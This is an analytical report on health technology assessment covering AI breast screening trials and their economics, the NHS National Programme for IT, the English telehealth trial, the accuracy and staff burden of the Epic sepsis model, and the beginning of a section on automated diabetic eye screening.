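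*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* concludes that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence on its own, since slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble tend to look the same. The tumour types are better evidence. Hernström and colleagues report that 21 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of types that tend to grow faster, and 12 of the 23 extra in situ cancers were high-grade. There was no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be overdiagnosed. However, about 30 of the extra invasive cancers were probably luminal A, the slowest-growing type.

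Overdiagnosis also raises the trial's sensitivity figures, since an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. If all 65 cancers were overdiagnosed, which is very unlikely, excluding them would lower sensitivity to 77% and remove about half of the improvement over two radiologists. Later screening rounds could help to show how much overdiagnosis there was. If AI-supported reading mostly brings diagnosis forward, women in that group should have fewer cancers at their next screens.

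### What the economic models assume

Several teams have modelled the lifetime costs and QALYs of AI in breast screening. The figures below are per woman, compared with usual practice in each country.

| Country and use of AI | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: AI decides which mammograms need a second reader | −€59 | 0.0108 | saves money |
| UK: AI replaces one of two readers | −£31 | 0.00019 | saves money |
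| UK: AI replaces both readers | −£160 | 0.00009 | saves money |
| UK: AI added to two readers | £73 | 0.00023 | £317,423 |
| US: AI added to 3D mammography | $936 | 0.0031 | $303,279 |

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) based the Swedish figures in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* on MASAI's early safety results. In their main analysis, a second radiologist reads every mammogram scoring 8 or more, as at Linköping University Hospital. Per 1,000 women, AI saves €20,703 in reading costs, but the licence costs €20,840. With small extra costs elsewhere, screening costs €552 more. The €59 saving per woman therefore comes entirely from cheaper cancer treatment, because the model moves cancers from the interval group to the screening group, where doctors catch them earlier.

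That step assumes that AI finds only cancers that would have appeared anyway within two years. Each extra cancer found at screening then removes one interval cancer, so the model's interval cancer rate roughly halves. In MASAI the rate fell by 12%, and it may not have fallen at all. If the model's benefits shrank in proportion, 1,000 women would gain under 3 QALYs instead of 10.8, and the saving would be about €14,000. The first year of treatment for an in situ cancer costs about €12,650 in the model, so the saving would disappear if there were slightly more than one overdiagnosed cancer per 1,000 women over 35 years of screening.

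MASAI's own rule, which uses a second reader only for mammograms scored 10, saves more reading. Lyth and colleagues estimate the net saving on screening at €5,394 per 1,000 women, or about 30 cents a mammogram. They estimate that reading costs only €2.70 per mammogram because a radiologist reads 29 an hour. At that speed, the 48,000 readings saved in MASAI would take about 1,700 hours, perhaps a year's work for one full-time radiologist. In a country short of radiologists, that time may be worth much more than its wage cost, but only if the radiologists have other patients to see.

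Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast*, modelled the UK programme with results from another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which used different software. They put the cost of one reading at £25.11, or about €29, nearly eleven times the Swedish figure. AI costs £5.91 per mammogram in their model, including set-up and oversight, so replacing a reader saves a lot of money. But Lyth and colleagues say an earlier British study implied a cost per reading close to the €4.80 that outside companies charge in Sweden, which would make the software more expensive than the reading it replaces.

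The size of the reading cost matters because the UK result depends almost entirely on the money saved. For 100,000 women, replacing one reader gains 19 QALYs directly and saves £3.1 million, which would buy another 155 QALYs at £20,000 each. If the radiologists are still paid for those hours, no money is freed and the 155 QALYs are not gained. AI would then add about £20 in discounted costs for a woman who attends five screens, for a gain of 0.00019 QALYs. That is more than £100,000 per QALY, leaving aside any savings on treatment. The case for replacing both readers depends even more on the savings, since the plausible range for its health effect runs from a loss of 77 QALYs per 100,000 women to a gain of 94.

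Hill and Roadevin's results also leave little room for overdiagnosis. All four strategies lead to exactly 8,941 first cancers per 100,000 women, so AI changes when and how doctors find cancers but not the total number found. MASAI's 65 extra cancers are hard to reconcile with that result unless nearly all of them would have been found later without AI.

The American model in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* does include extra in situ (non-invasive) cancers. AI finds 21% more of them, which adds to costs without improving health. It also prevents 0.13 deaths and 49 false alarms per 1,000 women, but it saves no reading time to offset its cost. If every $104,000 of extra spending displaces one QALY, screening 1,000 women with AI would gain about 3 QALYs and displace 9. The extra cost would have to fall by about two-thirds to break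 even.

### Deaths, and the next version

MASAI didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and a trial large enough to do so is probably impossible. Hill and Roadevin predict that replacing one reader with AI would reduce breast cancer deaths from 1,545 to 1,506 per 100,000 women over their lifetimes. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about three million women, followed for the rest of their lives. Assessors will have to estimate deaths from a surrogate outcome, the stage at which doctors find each cancer. Stage is a poor surrogate for overdiagnosed cancers, because finding them looks like early detection but prevents no deaths.

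MASAI also tested one version of one product, at four sites that all used the same make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. A conditional recommendation from NICE, which it can give to AI tools, could require hospitals elsewhere to report their interval cancers and total cancers while they use the software. Those figures would be useful even in Sweden, because the product has changed since the trial. In the Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, the newer version's advantage was limited to cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Among interval cancers, which radiologists had not found, the newer version gave its top score to 44.5%, against 45.0% for the version in MASAI.

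## The NHS National Programme for IT and the English telehealth trial

American insurers paid for CAD one mammogram at a time, so Medicare could end the separate fee by changing its billing codes. The Department of Health, which then ran the NHS in England, made a much larger commitment in 2003 and 2004, when it signed ten-year contracts to put electronic patient records into hospitals, clinics and GP practices across the country. Most of the software did not yet exist. A few years later, the department tested digital home monitoring for people with chronic illness in a randomised trial, but ministers announced a national roll-out before the researchers had worked out whether the equipment was worth its cost.

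### What the National Programme for IT bought

Tony Blair's government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002, when GPs already kept records on computers but hospitals still relied mostly on paper. The programme was supposed to give every patient a detailed record that GPs and hospitals could both open, and a short summary for emergency staff. The National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending auditor, reported in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that the Department of Health had awarded five regional contracts, worth about £5 billion, to four suppliers. The department wanted the detailed records working almost everywhere by the end of 2007 and complete by 2010.

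By March 2011 the department and the NHS had spent £6.4 billion of an expected £11.4 billion. About £2 billion of that had gone on national systems, including a broadband network, secure email and an archive that lets doctors view X-rays on any hospital screen. Most of these worked. The department said radiologists were reporting on 75% of X-rays within 48 hours, up from 40% before the archive, although a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise the archive caused.

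The detailed records had cost another £2.7 billion, and most of them had not arrived.

| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems still planned in March 2011 | Systems delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
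| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Even the delivered systems did less than the department had ordered. Electronic prescribing in hospitals, one of the main expected benefits for patients, was still to come in later versions. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on records had not been value for money and saw no reason to expect better from the £4.3 billion still to be spent. The department replied that the money had not been wasted, because more than half of trusts had received a system.

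At the York estimate of £13,000 per QALY, spending £2.7 billion on other NHS care would have produced roughly 200,000 QALYs. Nobody could say how many QALYs the records had produced or how much money they had saved.

### Why it was hard to stop

The contracts gave each supplier a whole region for ten years, which left the department with little bargaining power. Accenture gave up its two regions in 2007, and the department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after they disagreed over who should pay for changes. Only BT and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) remained. When the department cut the London contract, it dropped 1,243 GP practices, the ambulance service and about half of the acute hospitals, but the price fell by only £73 million, from £1,021 million. The standard system had not suited the hospitals, and BT charged more to adapt it.

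In January 2009 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee gave a further reason. Its chairman explained in UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) that taxpayers could still owe the suppliers money if trusts decided not to use the systems. The department had some protection because it paid for a system only after the trust had confirmed that it was working. But no payment depended on whether patients' health improved, and software can work as specified without improving it.

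The programme also had no stage at which the wider roll-out depended on results from the first hospitals. In 2007, four years after the first contracts, the Public Accounts Committee reported that suppliers had not finished essential clinical software. In 2011 the department reported that 91% of the functions of the acute hospital system in London and the South had "been proven to work", but it counted a function as proven once a single ward or unit in one trust was using it.

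The third weakness was that officials forecast the benefits but hardly measured them. In August 2011, the committee's chair said in UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that the department had been unable to show what the spending on records had achieved. According to the trade news site Digital Health, the final statement of costs and benefits in 2013 gave benefits of £3.7 billion up to March 2012 and a forecast of £10.7 billion over the life of the systems, against costs of £9.8 billion.

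The predicted surplus of £0.9 billion depended on £7 billion of benefits that had not yet happened, and a 13% shortfall in those would have erased it. In its *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013), the National Audit Office found the department's method structured and logical, but most trusts had sent in patchy data, according to Digital Health's *Trusts failed to report NPfIT benefits* (2013). The Independent reported that the £9.8 billion cost figure left out the cost of ending Fujitsu's contract and the future costs of Lorenzo, CSC's record system, which the department now expected 22 trusts to take instead of 220.

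When the department announced in September 2010 that it would honour the remaining contracts, £2.7 billion had been spent and could not be recovered, so the decision should have rested on the £4.3 billion still to be spent. The National Audit Office asked for a new business case based on that remaining spending. The government declared the programme over in 2011, but the contracts continued. National Health Executive's *NPfIT among 'worst contracting fiascos in history'* (2013) reports that the committee found in 2013 that the only change the department could identify was in how it governed the work.

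### The Wachter review and the ten-year wait for savings

In 2015 the government asked an outside group, the National Advisory Group on Health Information Technology in England, how to try again. The group's report, *Making IT work* (2016), is usually called the Wachter review after its chair, the American doctor Robert Wachter. It attributes the failure to too much central control, too little involvement of doctors and nurses, and trying to do too much too fast. But the group advised the NHS to "learn, but not over-learn" from the failure. Central purchasing had worked for the network and the X-ray archive, and by one estimate central negotiation had saved £4.5 billion on the regional contracts. If every hospital bought whatever it liked, hospitals might be unable to read each other's records.

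GP practices offered a better model. Enthusiasts were building their own systems in the 1970s, and in 1982 the government offered to pay half the cost for practices that wanted a computer. It later covered the full cost of systems that met its standards, and GPs could choose among them. By the mid-2000s nearly every practice had electronic records. International studies of these records in primary care have found mixed effects on quality and cost. But the government was paying for software that GPs had already found useful, and they could reject a bad product without the whole scheme failing.

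The review also warned that savings from health IT may take ten years or more to appear, because hospitals tend to start by putting their paper routines on a screen and redesign the work only gradually. Early gains are more likely to be in safety and quality. Wachter's group drew the ten-year figure from other industries, such as banking and retail, so it applies to hospitals only by analogy.

If the figure is right, a one-year trial would miss most of the savings, and discounting would reduce the value of those that came late. The managers of a failing programme could also say for a decade that the savings were still on their way. Wachter's group recommended funding the hospitals that were ready first, tying the money to local plans, and paying independent evaluators to report during each phase as well as at the end. England faces the same choice about when to look for results from its current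 £10 billion technology programme.

### The Whole System Demonstrator trial

Telehealth here means equipment that lets patients measure their own vital signs at home and send the readings to a nurse. A patient with heart failure might weigh herself each morning, because sudden weight gain can mean that fluid is building up. If the reading is out of range, a nurse calls her or arranges a visit before she needs an ambulance. Earlier trials were mostly small and had conflicting results, so the Department of Health paid for a large one, the Whole System Demonstrator, in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham.

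*Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reported the first results. The team randomised GP practices instead of individual patients, because local staff were unlikely to accept giving the equipment to some of a practice's patients and refusing it to others. Recruiters wrote to 15,171 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting lung disease), and 3,230 from 179 practices took part. Practices in one group offered telehealth on top of usual care for a year. Patients in the other group had usual care and were promised telehealth afterwards if they still qualified.

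| Over 12 months | Telehealth | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Died | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| Emergency admissions per person | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Days in hospital per person | 4.87 | 5.68 |

The telehealth group had 37 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the usual-care group. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this difference, and bias is a more likely one. Recruiters often knew which group a practice was in when they signed up its patients, so they could have unintentionally steered sicker people into one group. Practices offering telehealth also recruited fewer patients, a median of 8.5 against 12. Emergency admissions in the usual-care group rose from 0.13 per person in the three months before the trial to 0.18 in its first three months. When Steventon and colleagues excluded those first three months, the difference between the groups in the share of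 patients admitted was no longer statistically significant.

In the trial's favour, the two groups looked similar at the start, and the difference in deaths remained after adjusting for each patient's predicted risk of emergency admission. The team also had hospital and death records for 98% of the patients. An earlier review of many small trials had found that home monitoring reduced deaths from all causes among people with heart failure, but a trial with 1,653 such patients had found no significant effect.

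The researchers also sent questionnaires to 1,573 of the patients. In *Effect of telehealth on quality of life and psychological outcomes*, Cartwright, Hirani and colleagues found that telehealth made no meaningful difference to quality of life, anxiety or depression after four or twelve months.

### £92,000 per QALY

Henderson, Knapp and colleagues published the economic results in March 2013, in *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions*. They put the cost of equipment and monitoring at £1,847 per person per year. Patients with telehealth reported using fewer other services, which offset part of this. A correction published a week later gives total yearly costs of £6,511 with telehealth and £5,401 without, a difference of £1,110. The gain was 0.012 QALYs, or about four days of full health, and could easily have been zero.

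Telehealth cost about £92,000 per QALY gained. The probability that it was cost-effective was 11% at £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range at the time, and lower at £20,000. For every 1,000 patients, telehealth gained 12 QALYs, but the same money would have produced 37 elsewhere in the NHS at £30,000 each, or 56 at £20,000 each.

English buyers had paid far more for equipment than North American buyers. An 80% cut in equipment prices would have lowered the ICER to £52,000. If the monitoring centres had also taken on as many patients as planned, with no extra staff and no loss of benefit, the ICER would have fallen to £12,000, and telehealth would have had a 61% chance of being cost-effective at a £30,000 threshold. Together these assumptions are optimistic, but the result was a reason to keep testing.

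### Why the deaths and the costs pointed different ways

The gain of 0.012 QALYs does not include the trial's most dramatic result, 37 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Henderson and colleagues calculated the gain from questionnaires, which patients who had died could not complete, and left out the difference in deaths. They used the 965 patients with cost data at the start and end of the year. By the end of the year, 38% of the original questionnaire group had dropped out.

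Whether telehealth was worth buying therefore depended heavily on whether that difference was real. If it was, suppose the 37 survivors had the trial's average quality of life (0.55) and average cost of care (£5,400 a year). Each extra year they lived would add about 20 QALYs, but paying for their care would displace about 7 elsewhere at £30,000 per QALY. Telehealth would then break even if they lived about 1.8 years longer on average, or about 4.2 years longer at £20,000 per QALY. These figures assume no further spending on telehealth after the first year, which favours it. The patients were about 70 on average and had serious illnesses, so 1.8 extra years is quite plausible and 4.2 less so.

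If the difference in deaths came from how patients were recruited, the £92,000 figure stands. I know of no way to tell from the trial's data whether it did. A halving of deaths with no change in quality of life looks too large to take at face value, but ignoring it would also be wrong. A second trial in which recruiters did not know each practice's group would have had a high value of information.

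### What ministers did

In December 2011, six months before the first journal paper and without waiting for the cost results, the Department of Health published four pages of early findings, *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011). It reported that telehealth, "if used correctly", could cut deaths by 45%, emergency admissions by 20% and hospital charges by 8%, but gave no absolute numbers for deaths. The 8% excluded the cost of telehealth itself, and Steventon and colleagues later reported that the difference in hospital costs, £188 per person, was not statistically significant.

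The same week, Prime Minister David Cameron told an audience in London, "We've trialled it, it's been a huge success", according to The Independent's *Cameron plans early access to new drugs for patients*. The government promised to put remote monitoring devices in three million people's homes within five years, under a campaign called Three Million Lives. The campaign also covered telecare, meaning sensors and alarms for people who need social care, although the department was still waiting for the results of a separate telecare trial. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* later showed no clear effect on hospital admissions, with 46.8% of people with telecare admitted, against 49.2% of those without it.

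In March 2012 the care minister, Paul Burstow, said that telehealth and telecare could save the NHS up to £1.2 billion over five years (Department of Health, *Telehealth and Telecare could save NHS £1.2 billion*, 2012). At the trial's prices, telehealth for three million people would instead have added about £3.3 billion a year to health and social care costs. In November 2012, five months after Steventon and colleagues had warned that the savings were small and uncertain, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, promised telehealth to 100,000 people during 2013. Seven areas, called pathfinders, would sign contracts with suppliers, who would provide the equipment at no upfront cost. The UK government's *UK to be 'world leader' on health technology, says Hunt* repeats the 45% figure.

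Very little of this happened. By September 2013 the active pathfinder areas had a total of 2,368 telehealth patients, according to Telecare Aware's *3ml pivots, Lancashire telecare turns*. NHS England, which had taken over the campaign that April, dropped the pathfinders and the 100,000 target, and in 2014 it replaced the campaign with a programme to help local buyers choose and evaluate such services. In Cashman's *New technology can improve the health services delivered to millions of people*, NHS England gave the risk of missing the target as its reason and did not mention the £92,000 figure.

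### Would an assessment have changed either decision?

An assessor in 2003 could not have calculated an ICER for the electronic records, because there was no finished product and no evidence on patients. That would have been a good reason to recommend them only for research, or conditionally in a few places. The comparator would have been hospitals buying their own systems to common standards, which is roughly what the department turned to in 2009. A trial covering all the hospitals and GP practices in one city could also have tested record sharing, which a trial in a single hospital would miss.

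I doubt the advice alone would have been enough. The National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee repeatedly raised problems from 2006, but the department kept going. Even the National Audit Office still thought the original vision was feasible in 2008. An assessment would have made a difference only if the department had been required to wait for it before signing the contracts, and speed was one of the government's main aims. The broadband network and the X-ray archive would probably have gone ahead either way.

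The department had already paid for most of an assessment of telehealth, but the economic analysis was not published until fifteen months after the Prime Minister's announcement in December 2011. If ministers had been required to see the cost per QALY before announcing a national purchase, they would have said something different. A NICE committee reviewing the results in 2013 would most likely have limited telehealth to research on its effect on deaths and on cheaper equipment.

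The early announcement did much less damage than the records contracts, because the department had not committed to buying anything. Local health services had to find suppliers and agree terms, and most got no further than talks. Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder project put out of misery* reports that only Worcestershire had put a contract out to tender by February 2013, and that it gave up that September because no supplier would share the financial risk. The NHS was being reorganised at the time, which probably made agreement harder. But if telehealth had been saving hospitals as much as ministers said, a supplier should have been willing to share that risk.

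## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

American hospitals could adopt the Epic sepsis model far more easily than English health services could adopt telehealth, because it came inside record software that many of them already had. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and more than half of American hospitals and health systems use the company's record software. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using it. That year, researchers outside the company published the first large test of its accuracy, which did not measure whether using the model improved patients' outcomes.

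### How the model works and why it spread

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and speed seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, although patients treated late may differ in other ways from those treated early. The early signs of sepsis are vague, so an automatic warning is appealing.

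Epic built the first version of its sepsis model using data from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that the score is meant to represent the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. His hospital alerted staff at a score of 6.

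Federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis care, so managers had a reason to want a warning system. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic's model also spread because it was easy to add to the record system and federal regulation was loose. Epic told customers that the model was accurate, and no rule required anyone to compare it with what doctors and nurses already did.

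### The Michigan study

Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The team excluded scores that came after sepsis had begun.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | How often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, where 50% is a coin toss | 63% |
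| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis who triggered an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis | 95% |

The last figure is less impressive than it sounds because 93% of all the patients had no sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to assess about eight patients for each case found. Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for the same strategy, which doesn't fit the study's counts. If staff responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to make 109 assessments per case.

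An assessor would care most about how many patients the model might help beyond what doctors do without it. Doctors had given antibiotics on time to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. That leaves 183 for whom an alert might have made a difference, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Another 680 or so patients got late antibiotics and no alert, so the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients whom doctors were slow to treat.

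Epic reported discrimination of 76% to 83% for the model. Singh explains the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could appear accurate by giving higher risk scores to patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on a later Michigan study that tested this directly and found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the model's accuracy as 87% at first, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected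 sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. It said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. It also said Michigan had set the alert threshold too low, which produced more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The Prisma study measured deaths, which is the right outcome, but other improvements in sepsis care could also explain the reduction. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis, and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined sepsis and its timing.

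Other hospitals also found the first version weak. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results for 922,754 patients and found a discrimination of 65%. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies covered its first-generation models.

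Epic released a substantially different sepsis model in 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. For each system, they picked the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

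| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% | Discrimination | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 82% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 85% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Georgia | 37 | 90% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 92% | 20% | 21 |

The revised model did better than the first at every site. Its discrimination was still 80% to 90% when the team counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The results probably overstate its performance somewhat, because the alerts were live and could have prompted the orders that the definition of sepsis relies on. The team also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

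How predictions are counted also has a large effect on measured performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first scored it in the usual way, using each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score at any time. Discrimination was 86%, with six false alerts for each true one. But clinicians who get an alert don't know whether it falls in the eight hours before sepsis. When the team judged each prediction at the time the model made it, discrimination fell to 62%, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

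Hospitals often mute alerts for several hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this for the revised model. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting for eight hours cut discrimination to 53%, probably because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that mattered. They tested the untuned version at a single health system, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere, but a hospital should measure the loss before muting alerts.

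### What the alerts cost in staff time

Sepsis alerts take staff time to answer, which the licence fee does not include. In a Michigan children's intensive care unit with a different sepsis alert, a nurse had to complete a second screen after each alert, and a positive result led to a bedside meeting. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that 503 of 895 alerts led to a nurse's screen, and 8% of those screens were positive.

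None of these studies measured how long staff spent responding to an alert, so the table below uses assumed times per alert of ten minutes for a nurse, to check the record and repeat the vital signs, and five minutes for a doctor.

| Use of the alerts | Alerts per case | Nurse time per case | Doctor time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, one alert per patient | 8 | 1 h 20 min | 40 min |
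| First version, one alert per patient, counting only cases that doctors treated late | 38 | 6 h 20 min | 3 h 10 min |
| First version, every alert, sepsis within 4 hours | 109 | 18 h 10 min | 9 h 5 min |
| Revised version, one alert per patient | 4–8 | 40 min–1 h 20 min | 20–40 min |
| Revised version, every alert, sepsis within 12 hours | 21–35 | 3 h 30 min–5 h 50 min | 1 h 45 min–2 h 55 min |

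Doctors would spend much less time if they saw only the patients who failed the nurse's check, but the nurses would save nothing.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first version of the model produced 953 alerts a day across the hospitals shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, or about 40 per hospital, with no more than one per patient per day. On the same assumptions, these alerts would take nearly seven hours of nurses' time and over three hours of doctors' time at each hospital every day.

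These hours could still be worth their cost. If an hour of staff time is worth $100, the nine and a half hours behind each late-treated case cost $950. At the American estimate of $104,000 per QALY, the same money spent elsewhere would produce about three days of full health, and a patient who gets antibiotics sooner could easily gain more. But a ward has a fixed number of nurses on a shift, so either the time comes from other patients or the nurses stop responding, in which case the alerts take almost no staff time but don't help patients. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the October 2026 commentary.

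This weakens some optimistic forecasts. In *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, Rogers, Boussina and colleagues (2023) estimated that well-tuned sepsis alerts could save Medicare's parent agency $4.6 billion of the $5.2 billion a year it pays in excess costs for sepsis patients. They modelled the harm of a false alarm as overtreatment, such as unnecessary antibiotics and their side effects, and assumed that doctors would follow between half and all of the alerts.

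### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

The evidence that looks strongest comes from another product, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Its model does not use antibiotic orders. It flagged 6.7% of visits and 82% of sepsis cases at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between 2018 and 2020. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors and other senior clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts.

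*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of about 19%.

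The study did not randomise patients or hospitals, although the October 2026 commentary calls it a trial. All of them had the alert, and the groups differed in how clinicians responded. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins were more likely to dismiss an alert when a patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. Those patients might have died more often even if clinicians had answered the alert quickly, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that are in the records. An assessor also needs to know what would have happened without TREWS, which this comparison does not show. Some of the patients with a confirmed alert had obvious sepsis, and their doctors would have treated them promptly anyway.

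A small randomised trial of Epic's first version provides more direct evidence. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 patients in MetroHealth's emergency department to usual care, either alone or with a visible sepsis flag and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the flag group spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial covered one department for a few months and can't separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's. Still, it suggests that a model with poor accuracy can help when someone is ready to act on its flags, so the Michigan study did not prove the model useless.

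### Accuracy that changes between sites and over time

Accuracy studies after deployment can show whether a vendor's figures hold and how many alerts a ward will get, but their results may not transfer to other hospitals. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan had to use 14 to catch the same share. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Differences between hospitals partly explain this. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The revised version also did worse at the two specialist centres, where more sepsis begins after admission and is harder to predict.

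A hospital's own result can also go out of date. In the study of 24 hospitals, patient numbers fell by 35% between the third week before and the third week after the first COVID-19 case, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The rise may not have been an error, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers could not tell whether it was, because they did not measure accuracy.

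Local validation can catch such changes, but each hospital has to pay for it, and it can miss untreated sepsis. The clinical definition in the 2026 study counts sepsis only in patients who eventually had a culture and antibiotics, so if the model gives no alert for a patient whose sepsis was never treated, that counts as correct. Accuracy studies also cannot show whether alerts led to earlier treatment or fewer deaths. A hospital could find out by first running the model without alerts to set the threshold, then switching on the alerts ward by ward in random order. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model, so the better results from 2026 do not apply to their patients.

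## Automated reading of diabetic eye scans

Software that reads diabetic eye scans can replace a step that a person does or add one that nobody was doing, whereas hospitals added the Epic sepsis model to work that doctors and nurses were already doing. The software's comparator is an eye specialist's examination in some places, a trained grader in others, and often no examination at all elsewhere. Economists have compared similar software with each of these and reached different conclusions.

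### The task and the first autonomous system

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak, and later the eye may grow fragile new ones that bleed and cause scarring. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. Doctors can treat it with lasers, injections or surgery, and treatment works best early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retina every year or two and refer people with more serious damage to a specialist.

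IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reads diabetic eye scans without a doctor. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye while the software checks their quality. A second algorithm then looks for signs of damage, such as bleeding. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the result is either to refer the patient or to screen again in 12 months.

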